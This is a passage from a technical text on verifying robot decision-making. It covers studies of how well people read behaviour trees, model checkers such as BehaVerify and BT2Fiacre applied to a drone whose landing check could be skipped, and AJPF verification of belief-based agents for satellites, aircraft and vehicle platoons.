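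Most of the evidence on behaviour trees is about building them. In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people, mainly engineering students and software developers, to program a simulated robot arm in 15-minute tasks. Scores ran from 0, for a tree that does nothing, to 100, for the best tree any participant made. People averaged 30 when they built trees by hand and 91 with an assistant that combined a language model, a planner and automatic optimisation.

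These scores are weak evidence of whether people understood the trees, because a participant could load the assistant's suggestion without studying it. The assistant scored 88 on its own once a person had set the goal, so human editing added only three points. Some participants rejected suggestions that already solved the task, then tried to do better and failed, perhaps because they distrusted the assistant or could not recognise a correct tree. Several wrote that behaviour trees were hard to grasp at first. The tasks contained no random events, because early trials had suggested that trees which handle them would be too difficult to build in the time available. The study therefore did not test whether people can follow a tree's reactions to unexpected events, although those reactions are the main reason for using one.

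Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, compared the two notations using the graphical editors Groot and FlexBE. Participants rated both above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension, and rated state machines slightly higher for usability. Such ratings measure how well people think they understand a notation. The capture-the-flag players showed how much this can differ from what people get right.

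### What remains untested

None of these experiments tested engineers checking their own robot with their usual tools. Most participants first saw the notation that day and worked on an invented task for an hour or less. An engineer knows which behaviour would be strange for their robot, can run a simulation when in doubt, and has months to learn the model. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with another formal language, Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. But experienced people still make errors, as the researchers' mistakes with LTL show, and engineers may overlook a fault in a model because they know what it was supposed to do.

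The two capture-the-flag studies also tested people on constraints written as formulas, not on behavioural models. A formula usually permits many plans, while a behaviour tree selects one action in each situation, so predicting the next action from a tree may well be easier than judging a formula. But to decide whether the tree ever does something dangerous, people still have to consider every possible run, so they could also tend to stop at the first good example when reading trees.

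### A test that a project could run

A team that wants to call its model intelligible can test it on the people who will read it. For the delivery robot's behaviour tree, the test could go as follows:

1. Recruit operators, maintenance engineers and safety reviewers who did not write the tree. Give them the training and reference material they would have at work.
2. Ask for predictions. For example, what does the robot do if it is carrying a parcel, its battery is low and someone is standing in its path? Run the model to obtain the correct answers, because its designers can misread it as well.
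3. Plant faults in some copies of the tree. If the battery branch comes before the path branch, the robot drives to its charger even when someone is in the way. Ask whether the robot can ever drive towards a person, and don't tell readers how many copies are faulty.
4. After each answer, ask how likely the reader thinks it is to be correct, and why they chose it. The reasons help to separate slips from misunderstandings.
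5. Repeat the test with new questions and the tools that readers normally use, such as a simulator or a display of counterexamples. Half of the readers should start with the tools, so that practice does not favour either condition.
6. Ask which format they prefer at the end, and report this separately.

A pilot with two or three people who think aloud will expose ambiguous questions. Greenman and colleagues found that some apparent errors were reasonable readings of their English wording. "Blue will turn on", for instance, can mean that the blue light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on.

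Overall accuracy is a poor summary of the results. If one tree in ten is faulty, a reader who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no faults. The team should report the share of faults readers caught and the share of sound trees they rejected. It should also compare average confidence with accuracy, and examine every wrong answer a reader gave with high confidence.

The number of readers limits what the team can claim. If 29 people each examine one faulty tree and all find the fault, the team can be 95% confident that similar readers would miss that kind of fault less than 10% of the time. Twenty-nine answers from three people would be much weaker evidence, since one person's answers are not independent. Few projects have 29 suitable readers, but the team can still learn from a smaller test which parts of the model people misread.

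If readers keep missing a fault, the team can rename a condition, split a branch or add an example run. Siu and colleagues suggest showing several versions and asking which one is valid, because people tend to approve a version shown alone. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) notes that constructing counterexamples takes formal expertise that non-experts may lack, so software should generate the runs and people should judge them. After any change, the team needs to test new readers, because the original ones have already learned where the faults were. If the tree is only a surrogate model, the correct answers must come from the policy that controls the robot, or readers could pass the test and still mispredict what the robot does.

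## Checking every possible run of a behaviour tree

Readers in the capture-the-flag studies often stopped looking once they had found one plan that worked. A model checker covers every state the model can reach, so it is well suited to finding out whether a tree can ever do something dangerous, a question that people answer badly. Model checkers do not accept behaviour trees as input, which used to be an obstacle, but several tools now translate the trees automatically. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) demonstrate one of these tools, *BehaVerify*, on a small drone.

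### What the user writes and what comes back

The drone flies over a grid of 20 by 20 squares. It has a goal square, and whenever it gets there it receives a new one, which can be anywhere on the grid. The user describes this in a single text file with three parts: the tree, the environment and the properties. In words, the tree is:

```
Selector
  1. Sequence:  drone at goal?  then  ask for a new goal
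  2. choose north, south, east or west
```

"Ask for a new goal" returns running, so the selector stops there on that tick. On all other ticks, the condition fails and the drone chooses a direction regardless of where the goal is.

The environment part covers whatever the tree does not control, here the positions of the drone and the goal. These change only between ticks. If the tree has requested a new goal, the goal moves to any square. If the tree has chosen a direction, the drone moves one square that way, or stays put if it is already at the edge. Both choices are nondeterministic: the model allows every option and the checker explores them all, whereas a simulator would pick one at random.

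The properties can be in LTL or CTL. With *at_goal* meaning that the drone and the goal are on the same square, two natural ones are:

- AG AF at_goal: whatever has happened so far, the drone will eventually reach its goal.
- AG EF at_goal: whatever has happened so far, the drone could still reach its goal.

BehaVerify turns the file into input for nuXmv, an established model checker. For each property, nuXmv either confirms that it holds or returns a counterexample. It confirms the AG EF property, because from any square some series of moves leads to the goal. It rejects the AG AF property, and the counterexample might look like this:

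| After tick | Choice made in the tick | Drone | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | New goal | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | North | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | South | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| 4 | North | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |

The situation after tick 4 is the same as after tick 2, so the drone can keep flying north and south forever. The AG in front of AF matters because the model starts the drone on its goal, which makes AF at_goal by itself true before the drone has moved.

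Assuming that the drone chooses every direction again and again does not make the property true, because it could still fly round a small square for ever, using all four directions without reaching the goal. A drone that chose each direction with probability one quarter would eventually reach the goal with probability 1, but nuXmv does not take probabilities into account. It is better to change the tree so that the drone always chooses a direction that brings it closer to the goal. It then reaches any goal on this grid within 38 moves, and AG AF at_goal becomes true.

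### Treating a whole tick as one transition

The obvious way to translate a tree is to make each visit to a node a separate transition. In tick 2 of the drone example, control passes from the selector to the sequence and then to the condition, which fails. Control then returns through the sequence to the selector, goes to the choice of direction and back to the selector, and then the environment moves the drone. One tick therefore takes eight states, and two ticks take 16 states with 15 transitions between them.

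Besides producing long traces, the plain encoding has to store which node is active and what each leaf last returned. A leaf can return three results, so each additional leaf triples the number of possible combinations. This growth, called state-space explosion, comes from tracking the tree's execution and is unrelated to the drones or goals being modelled.

BehaVerify's remedy, which Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding, is to work out the result of a complete tick and encode only that. For the drone, the tree part of a tick reduces to one rule:

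- If the drone is at its goal, ask for a new goal and choose no direction.
- Otherwise, ask for no new goal and choose any of the four directions.

Two ticks now take two transitions, and the checker stores nothing about individual nodes.

This is possible because a tick contains no loops. Each node runs at most once, in an order that the tree fixes, so the tick is a finite calculation. If a variable changes more than once during a tick, BehaVerify numbers each version, as compilers have long done with program code. When the new version follows from the old one, say as x + 1, the tool inserts that expression wherever the new value is needed, so the new version takes up no memory. Only a free choice, such as the drone's direction, needs its own variable.

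This compression preserves every possible outcome of a tick by giving each its own transition. When the drone is away from its goal, for example, four transitions lead out of the current state, one for each direction. Serbinowska and colleagues define a tree's meaning by what it does from tick to tick. The compressed model reproduces that behaviour, so every LTL or CTL formula about ticks has the same answer under the definition and in the model. In these formulas, X means "at the next tick", not "at the next node". A property can also refer to a value within a tick by naming its numbered version.

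### How much time the compression saves

Earlier work had found BehaVerify roughly a hundred times faster than a rival tool, MoVe4BT, but could not show why, because the tools differ in many ways, including what some nodes mean. For the new paper, Serbinowska and colleagues ran both encodings inside BehaVerify on the same artificial trees, with a limit of five minutes per check.

| Nodes | CTL, compressed | CTL, plain | LTL, compressed | LTL, plain |
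|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | Over 5 min |
| 519 | 0.24 s | Over 5 min | 13.62 s | Over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | Over 5 min | 153.65 s | Over 5 min |

On a tree with 263 nodes, BehaVerify checked the CTL property almost 500 times faster with the compressed encoding than with the plain one. The compressed model had fewer than 800 reachable states, compared with about 74,000 in the plain model. Both encodings gave the same verdict whenever the plain one finished. The speed difference between them was about as large as the difference between BehaVerify and MoVe4BT, which is good evidence that the encoding explains most of BehaVerify's speed.

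These tests are weaker evidence about how large a robot's tree can be. After compression, the number of states depends on the variables and their ranges, not on the number of nodes, and the test trees had only two variables, a counter and a yes-or-no value. Checking a single height limit on a more realistic drone tree with just over 30 nodes took 87 seconds, far longer than the CTL check of the 2,055-node tree. The drone's three-dimensional position alone has about 300,000 possible values. A team judging whether its tree can be checked should therefore count the values its variables can take before it counts nodes. Recording a battery level as "good", "low" or "critical" instead of as a percentage reduces that variable's possible values from 101 to three.

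### The drone that did not land

The realistic drone tree came from another project. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, had written it for a drone that surveys an area, and had verified it with a different tool, BT2Fiacre. Somewhat simplified, the main part is:

```
Restarting sequence
  1. Sequence with memory
       a. Selector:  measure battery; above critical?  else  land
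       b. Selector:  battery good?  else  fly to charging station
  2. Selector:  position known?  else  land
  3. take off and survey the area
```

Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify and found that its main part can run while the battery is critical without the landing action running in the same tick. This violates the property they specified, which is also what anyone reading the tree would expect, since the battery check is at the very top.

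The fault occurs in two steps. If the battery drops to low during the survey, branch a measures it and succeeds, because low is still above critical. Branch b then detects that the battery is not good and sends the drone to the charging station. The flight takes a while, so b returns running, and the sequence with memory records that it reached b.

On the next tick, the restarting sequence begins again with item 1, as it should. But the sequence with memory resumes at b, skipping the measurement and the landing in a. If the battery becomes critical on the way to the charger, the drone keeps flying until the flight action succeeds or fails.

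| Battery | Branch a | Branch b | Landing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Measures battery, succeeds | Starts flight to charger, returns running | Not needed |
| Critical | Skipped | Continues flight to charger | Never ticked |

Ingrand's paper prints the code generated for this sequence, and the code has the behaviour that causes the fault. When the last branch returns running, the code stores that branch's number and starts from it at the next tick. This suggests that the fault was in the original tree and did not come from BehaVerify's version, which is a reconstruction because the two tools define some nodes differently.

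Ingrand had also proved that, with each node taking one unit of time, the landing action starts within two units whenever the measuring node has just finished and the battery is critical. The proof does not cover ticks on which the measuring node does not run. He also ran the mission with random battery faults, and the drone landed as expected. A test would have exposed the problem only if the battery became low first and then critical during the flight to the charger.

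Serbinowska and colleagues point out that BT2Fiacre should in principle be able to find the fault, given enough computing power, because the relevant property had not been checked. The original model would probably have needed a change as well. Its battery variable changes only when the tree's own measuring node sets it, so the battery stays "low" for the whole flight, however long that lasts. Either the modelled battery has to be able to drain by itself, or the property to check has to be whether the tree keeps measuring it.

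One repair is to make item 1 a restarting sequence, so the drone measures its battery on every tick. The designer must then make sure starting to land also cancels the flight to the charger, and run the check again. Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree without nodes that remember, storing the necessary information on the blackboard. This also cut the height check from 87 seconds to half a second.

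### Reading a counterexample

A raw counterexample from nuXmv is a list of variable values that is hard to read without knowing both nuXmv and BehaVerify's encoding. BehaVerify can instead draw one picture of the tree for each tick, with every node coloured and labelled by its result. Leaves also show the values they wrote, and a box at the side lists the values at the start of the tick. Each tick is one transition, so a failure after six ticks produces six pictures, whatever the size of the tree.

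It helps to start at the last picture, with the node that should have run. In the drone's case, the landing action has no result, so no tick reached it. Its parent, branch a, has no result either, but the sequence above them does, so the sequence must have gone straight to b. The reader then goes back to the picture of the tick on which b first returned running, and finds the battery at "low". The cause can occur many ticks before the failure, so someone who looked only at the last picture might conclude that the battery check was missing from the tree.

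A counterexample may show a fault in the tree or in the model of the environment. The run that goes north and south for ever shows a fault in the tree. In Ingrand's model, for instance, the battery may go from any of its three levels to any other, so the model allows a run in which the battery recovers from critical to good in mid-air. If a property fails only on such runs, the designer should restrict the battery's transitions and record that the proof now assumes it never recharges in flight.

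### What the other tools do better

BehaVerify is not the best choice for every tree. It follows the PyTrees library, whose parallel nodes tick their children one after another, and it has no direct way to say how long an action takes. The three tools that Serbinowska and colleagues compare it with each offer something it lacks:

| | BehaVerify | MoVe4BT | BT2Fiacre | BT2BIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
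| LTL properties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CTL properties | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nodes that truly run in parallel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Properties with time limits | With a tick counter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural networks as leaves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Code to run on a robot | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A tick counter is an extra variable that goes up by one at each tick. It can be used to express limits such as "within 50 ticks", but it also multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values the counter can take.

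MoVe4BT handles durations directly. Its developers built it on Groot, the graphical editor for behaviour trees, so users draw the tree and then fill in fields for each action. In the example from MoVe4BT's *Tutorials*, a robot must go to a place and pick up a cube. For each action, the user can state when it succeeds or fails, what it changes and how many units of time it takes. Another field, the success threshold, guarantees that the action succeeds at least once in N attempts. This is a convenient way to rule out a gripper that fails for ever, but it assumes that the real gripper also succeeds at least once in N attempts.

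The tutorial then checks whether the robot, limited to 12 units of time, can reach a state in which it holds the cube. Like EF, this check needs only one run to succeed, so a positive answer does not mean that the robot always picks up the cube in time.

BT2Fiacre is the strongest of the four on timing. It turns each node into a small process with explicit time, and can prove time limits such as the two units for landing. The number depends on how much time the user assigns to a tick. A tick can pass through the whole tree in no time, each condition and action can take one unit, or every node can take one. In his *Documentation for BT2Fiacre*, Ingrand says that to write the translation he had to settle questions that tree designers usually leave to the library, such as whether the robot should halt the branches still running once a parallel node has succeeded, or wait for them. A program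 can also execute the same formal model on the robot, in place of an ordinary behaviour-tree library.

BT2Fiacre keeps the steps inside each tick, which makes the state space large. Ingrand's drone tree produced 49 million states, which took 76 minutes to build on a server with 256 GB of memory, and the standard navigation tree of ROS 2 produced 172 million in about 96 minutes. Once the states are built, most single properties take seconds or minutes to check. Serbinowska and colleagues describe their tool, BehaVerify, as several orders of magnitude faster than BT2Fiacre, but their measurements only partly support this. They stopped BT2Fiacre's height check after five minutes, so the results show only that BehaVerify was at least three times as fast on the original tree and at least 600 times as fast on the rewritten one. The two tools also checked slightly different trees.

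BT2BIP has the most careful published translation. *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* (2024) turns each node into a component and each link into a set of permitted interactions, and includes a proof that the translation is correct. Its two examples have become common test cases. One is a Mars rover that unfolds its solar panels when power is low and should hibernate in a storm. The tree checks for low power first, so the rover can have its panels out when a storm arrives. The other is a train that can open its door while moving. LAAS, the French laboratory where Ingrand works, reports that BT2Fiacre finds both faults too, and that they appear only when the tree runs repeatedly, so checking a single tick from the starting state would miss them. BehaVerify also rejects the safety properties of both trees. Three tools with quite different translations therefore agree,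 which gives some reassurance that none has a gross error.

BT2Fiacre or MoVe4BT is the better starting point for a robot whose arm and wheels move at the same time, or one with a deadline in seconds. BehaVerify is likely to be the only one of the four that finishes checking a large tree that does one thing at a time.

### How a passing check can mislead

BehaVerify's default checking method needs finite ranges, so all the ranges in a model are normally finite. Another method allows unbounded numbers, but not for CTL. A bound can make a property true regardless of the tree. The rule for the small drone keeps it on the grid, so "the drone never leaves the grid" would pass with any tree. Ingrand's survey drone may have a similar problem. He declares its flight level as a whole number from 0 to 3, with two metres per level, and then proves that the level never exceeds 3 and the drone never flies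 above six metres. A variable with that range cannot hold a 4, so the result may depend more on the declaration than on the tree. It would be safer to declare a range of 0 to 10 and check that the level stays at or below 3.

BehaVerify also assumes that the environment doesn't change during a tick and that every node returns immediately. In the model of the parcel robot, the corridor therefore can't change between "path clear?" and "deliver parcel", but in the real building someone can step out between the two. If a tick takes a few milliseconds, the robot sees the person on the next tick and the delay matters little. If one leaf waits two seconds for a slow camera, a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres on old information, and the proof doesn't cover that. Engineers should measure the longest tick on the real robot and treat it as one of the proof's assumptions.

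Checking values only between ticks can also miss errors. In the version of the train tree that LAAS reproduces, the tree sets a "stopped" flag when the speed is zero and never clears it. Suppose the train is standing still with its door closed. In the first tick, the tree sets the flag and raises the speed to 1. In the next, the flag is still set, so the tree opens the door at speed 1, and a later branch then slows the train to 0. Because the door was closed when that tick began and the train is stationary when it ends, "if the door is open, the speed is zero" holds at the end of every tick, even though the tree opened the door on a moving train. BehaVerify can check the values within a tick, but only if the property refers to them.

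Formulas can also pass because they say less than their author meant. Ingrand's untimed version of the landing property has this form as printed, with *critical* for a critical battery and *measured* for a measuring node that has just finished:

G(critical ∧ measured) → F land

By the usual rules for reading LTL, G applies only to the part in brackets, so the formula requires landing only on runs where the battery is critical and freshly measured at every step. The battery starts out good, so there are no such runs, and the formula is true of any tree, including one that never lands. The intended formula was presumably G((critical ∧ measured) → F land). The run times fit this reading, since the check took a thousandth of a second on a model with 49 million states, while the timed version, which Ingrand wrote in a different syntax, took 49 seconds. A quick way to catch such a formula is to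 delete the landing branch and run the check again, since a property that requires landing should then fail.

The hardest omission to catch is a property that nobody wrote. BT2Fiacre helps a little by generating standard checks for every node, such as whether it can ever succeed, fail or be halted. These checks find branches that no tick can reach, which are nearly always mistakes. They would not have found the battery fault, because the drone's landing action is reachable and works on most runs. Serbinowska and colleagues attribute that discovery to checking being quick and easy, because people try more properties when each takes a line to write and a minute or so to test. A hazard list like the dressing robot's is a better source of properties than the tree, because the tree contains only the dangers its designer had already thought of.

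## Verifying the decisions of belief-based agents

The survey drone that kept flying with a critical battery had skipped its battery measurement, so its memory still listed the level as "low". An investigator would want to know that, because a drone that ignores a critical battery needs a different repair from one that has not registered it. A belief-based agent, often called a BDI agent (for beliefs, desires and intentions), is a decision program that stores such information as explicit data. Its beliefs are the statements it currently treats as true, its goals are the situations it is trying to bring about, and its intentions are the goals it is acting on. A model checker can read all of these, so a property can refer to the reasons for an action as well as the action itself.

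### A small agent above ordinary controllers

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) that a robot's important choices belong in one small, separate agent, while conventional controllers and learned components do everything else. Each layer then gets evidence that suits it: formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the controllers, and physical tests for the hardware. This works because the agent's decisions rarely depend on exact sensor values, only on whether a value has crossed a threshold.

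A belief-based agent needs another program to turn measurements into beliefs. In the satellite software described in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a separate component turns readings such as fuel pressure into statements such as "thruster x is broken", and turns the agent's decisions into commands. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) confines neural networks to narrow jobs below the agent, such as classifying images.

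### One reasoning cycle

Dennis and Fisher's groups write their agents in Gwendolen, a language designed for verification. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of plans, and each plan has a trigger, a guard that must be true, and a list of things to do. Two plans are enough for a robot that slows down near people:

```
+!move_fast   : {~B person_near}  <-  perf(fast)
+!move_slowly : {B person_near}   <-  perf(slow)
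```

The first applies when the agent has the goal of moving fast and does not believe that a person is near. It tells the motion controller to drive fast. Suppose the delivery robot has both goals when someone comes out of an office:

1. **Update beliefs.** Perception reports a person, and the agent adds *person_near* to its beliefs.
2. **Select a goal.** The agent takes up one of its unfinished goals, say *move_fast*.
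3. **Choose a plan.** The guard of the only plan for *move_fast* is false, so the agent turns to *move_slowly*, whose guard is true.
4. **Form an intention.** The agent commits to this plan, so *move_slowly* is now an intention, while *move_fast* is still only a goal.
5. **Act.** The agent sends the command to drive slowly, and the cycle starts again.

The symbol ~B means that the agent lacks a belief, which is not the same as believing the opposite. If the person detector crashes before it has reported anyone, the agent has no belief about people and the first plan makes the robot move at full speed. A cruise-control agent by Dennis and colleagues is safer in this respect, because it accelerates only if it has the belief *safe*.

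### Running the agent's code on every combination of beliefs

The model checker for these programs is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). Its property language adds five operators to LTL. One of them uses the letter G, so AJPF writes "always" as [] and "eventually" as <>.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | Agent a believes f |
| G(a, f) | Agent a has the goal f |
| I(a, f) | Agent a has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
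| A(a, f) | The last action that changed the environment was f, by agent a |
| P(f) | An agent could perceive f in the environment |

With ¬ and → as before, a property for the two-plan agent is:

[] (B(robot, person_near) → ¬I(robot, move_fast))

At every point in every run, if the agent believes that a person is near, it does not intend to move fast. It may still have the goal of moving fast, as long as it has no plan under way to achieve that goal.

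Whether the two plans satisfy this property depends on how long an intention lasts, because the agent checks a plan's guard only when it chooses the plan. If "drive fast" takes the robot to the end of the corridor and someone steps out halfway, the agent holds the new belief and the old intention at once, which is a counterexample. Intentions persist by design because, according to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), persistence makes agents predictable and prevents constant replanning. The programmer can add a third plan that drops *move_fast* as soon as the agent believes *person_near*. Even then, the property holds only if the checker does not count the instant between gaining the belief and dropping the goal as a state.

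AJPF runs the agent program itself, a method called program model checking, whereas the behaviour-tree tools check a model translated from the tree. Fisher and Dennis explain in *Verifiable Autonomy* that Gwendolen programs run on Java, and that AJPF replaces the usual Java virtual machine with one that records each choice in a run, then goes back and takes the alternatives. A second program checks every run for a violation. To supply beliefs, the tester writes a small environment that picks them at random, and the checker follows every possible pick. The result covers every combination of the beliefs supplied, in any order, without a model of corridors or people. It also does not depend on a correct translation of the decision code.

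Checking this thoroughly takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations multiplies with every update. Dennis and colleagues reduced the number by letting beliefs change only when the agent acts, so their checks leave out changes that arrive while it is still deciding. They also had to work out by hand which beliefs could arrive. A faulty sensor could produce some of the combinations that look absurd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once.

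### What a proof about beliefs is worth

Fisher and colleagues propose proving that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, rather than proving that nothing bad ever happens. One of their reasons is that nobody can model the real world exactly. The other is that we consider a pilot's decision safe if it was the best one available given the information the pilot had, and they want to judge agents in the same way. After an accident, engineers can use this distinction between bad choices and bad outcomes to decide whether to repair the plans or the sensors.

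This kind of verification is limited because an agent's beliefs may be false. In one example, a robot searches collapsed buildings, and AJPF proved that it believes it can leave only if it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If either belief is false, the robot could still leave a survivor under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues say that this would not make the system incorrect, but that is true only in their narrow sense of "incorrect".

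Proving what a robot actually achieves, rather than what it believes, takes further assumptions. For a three-by-three grid, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the robot detects a person exactly when they are in the same square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. A logic prover could then derive that the robot really finds the person. If the person can move, the proof fails. The advantage over a detailed simulation is that these assumptions appear in the theorem, where a reader can dispute them.

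An agent also cannot knowingly choose a danger that its beliefs cannot represent or that its sensors never report. A reviewer should therefore compare the list of beliefs with the hazard analysis and confirm that each belief can arise.

The stored beliefs can also help a robot explain its decisions. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a rover in a nuclear waste store that could explain why it went to waypoint C instead of B by citing its belief that there was an obstacle. An inspector could also ask why it can't go to waypoint X, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevented it. This was a design, not a working system. An explanation based on a false belief would also be false.

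### Satellites and unmanned aircraft

The satellite study is good evidence that this kind of checking finds real faults, because the developers had written the software before the study and without verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on physical models of satellites. Model checking still exposed situations that the agent had no plan for, such as a thruster being reported broken after the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre, or a thruster breaking again after a successful repair. Fisher and colleagues also report that a satellite that received a new destination while recovering from a broken fuel line could try to move to two places at once.

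These are some of the times that Dennis and colleagues measured on a laptop. The checks concern different properties, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the check covered | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
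| Leader of four satellites, two formations | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

Ingrand's behaviour-tree tool built 49 million states in about the time AJPF needed for 16,609. That tool ran on a large server, and one AJPF state can involve far more computation, but the gap is still large. AJPF's slowness also affected what the researchers could prove. With one unreliable thruster, they showed that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, assuming that its path planning, movements and repairs succeed. With three unreliable thrusters, the corresponding formula was too large, so they proved only that the satellite either believes it is holding its position or believes that a thruster is broken.

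*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) combined model checking with flight simulation for an unmanned aircraft. The requirements came from the Rules of the Air, which human pilots must follow. The basic agent has 36 plans for taxiing, taking off, navigating, avoiding other aircraft and landing.

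Two of the rules conflict as written. Aircraft approaching each other head-on must turn right, while an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The formal version of the second rule applies only when the agent believes it is turning for navigation, so the agent can still turn right to avoid a collision. The people who formalised the rule had to add this sensible exception themselves. The formal version of the first rule is that if the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes its direction is to the right. Proving this does not show that the aircraft turns in time, but flight simulation can test that.

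### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which tells another vehicle to open a gap and then sends its agreement. The joining driver changes lane by hand, then automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) wrote the followers' decisions in Gwendolen and used AJPF to prove, among other things, that a vehicle never starts changing lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. Checking a single agent took around 12 hours.

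That proof does not show that the gap is open, which depends on the other vehicles, and checking all the agents together was infeasible. AJPF also has no clock, so it could not check how long joining takes. The researchers therefore used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. In less than three seconds, it verified properties of a leader and three followers, including that the gap is open before a vehicle receives permission and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. But the researchers had drawn the Uppaal model by hand, without the agents' beliefs and reasoning, so these results do not verify the code in the vehicles.

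They therefore proved a theorem that combines the two kinds of result:

1. Check each agent's code in surroundings without deadlines, where "the message arrives within three seconds" becomes "the message arrives eventually". These surroundings allow everything the real ones do and more, so any property that holds in them also holds in the real ones.
2. Check the timing of the whole platoon, replacing each agent with an automaton that has the same inputs and outputs.
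3. If both checks succeed, the complete platoon satisfies both sets of properties.

This works only if the agent's reasoning takes no time and no requirement mixes beliefs with deadlines, as in "within five seconds, the agent believes that it has joined". The automata must also match the code. Kamali and colleagues wrote formulas describing their automata's behaviour and verified them on the agent program, which confirms a match only for the behaviour that the formulas describe.

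The largest gap is that the verified agent code omits two procedures for communication delays, one to keep the platoon safe until the delay passes and one to dissolve the platoon if it does not. The designers wanted both, but AJPF could not verify any property when they were included. Such delays are among the situations in which a platoon is most dangerous. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later extended the method to the road space each vehicle occupies or seeks to claim, but still needed a separate tool for timing.

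### A smaller job for the agent

AJPF's slowness remained a common complaint, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) repeats it in presenting an alternative. Some current work tests belief-based agents in simulation, as in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026). The most direct recent successor to the early studies gives the agent much less to do. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, let ordinary, unverified navigation software drive a nuclear inspection robot, and use a Gwendolen agent only to stop it. The agent has a single plan:

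```
+too_close : {True}  <-  stop_moving, +stopped
```

The requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. AJPF cannot express "immediately", so the verified property became:

[] (B(agent, too_close) → <> B(agent, stopped))

This property is weaker than it looks, because a robot that stops ten seconds after hitting a drum satisfies it. A robot with failed brakes also satisfies it, because the plan itself adds the belief *stopped* straight after sending the command. The test environment printed in the paper supplies *stopped* at random but never supplies *too_close*. If the full version does the same, the agent never believes that it is too close during the check, and the property would hold even for an agent with no plans.

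More reassuringly, Benjumea and colleagues separately proved that a stop request replaces every driving command with zero speed, using a model of the software that passes on those commands. In laboratory tests they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They note that stopping is not always safe, for instance beside a radiation source. They also note that their prototype runs the agent and the navigation software on the same computer with the same laser scanner, so one fault could disable both.

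### Are 100,000 rules still transparent?

The usual argument for belief-based agents is that people can read their rules. In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser said that a logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a network with 200 nodes, but asked whether this would still hold with 100,000 of each. Fisher replied that high-level rules remain relatively transparent as their number increases, but that the methods of proof do not scale. The agent should therefore be as small as possible. Fisher hoped that a good choice of logical language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

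The second half of this reply is well supported, since one platoon follower took 12 hours to verify, but the first half is doubtful. A single rule is as easy to read in a large program as in a small one, and a log of beliefs can show which rule fired. Predicting what the whole program will do is much harder, because rules interact. The aircraft agent's 36 plans form 630 pairs, 1,000 rules form about half a million, and 100,000 form five billion. An interaction of this kind caused the fault in the satellite that tried to go to two places at once. In the capture-the-flag studies, people misjudged even short formulas, which gave them far less to keep track of.

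Keeping the agent small therefore makes it easier to read as well as to model-check. One way to do this is to divide the decisions between agents. The inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* has one agent that picks the next place to visit and another that picks the shortest route from those a planner offers. It helps to limit the number of beliefs as well as rules, because extra beliefs also make the check longer.

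A small agent also depends on other components to do the difficult work of producing its beliefs. The cruise-control agent's rule for accelerating is short because *safe* stands for an equation involving both cars' positions and speeds, their braking and their reaction time. Dennis and colleagues could rely on that belief because other researchers had already proved that a car that obeys the equation does not hit the one in front. No such equation defines *person_near* when a neural network derives it from a camera image.

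## Calculating the probability of success and failure

A camera-based detector will sometimes miss a person, so a robot that relies on such a detector cannot guarantee that it always stops for people. If a model allows for missed detections, an ordinary model checker returns the same counterexample whether the detector misses one person in ten or one in a million. Slipping wheels and people who block a corridor cause the same problem, because a model that includes them cannot satisfy "every parcel arrives", yet omitting them leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice. In such cases the team needs to know how often the robot fails.

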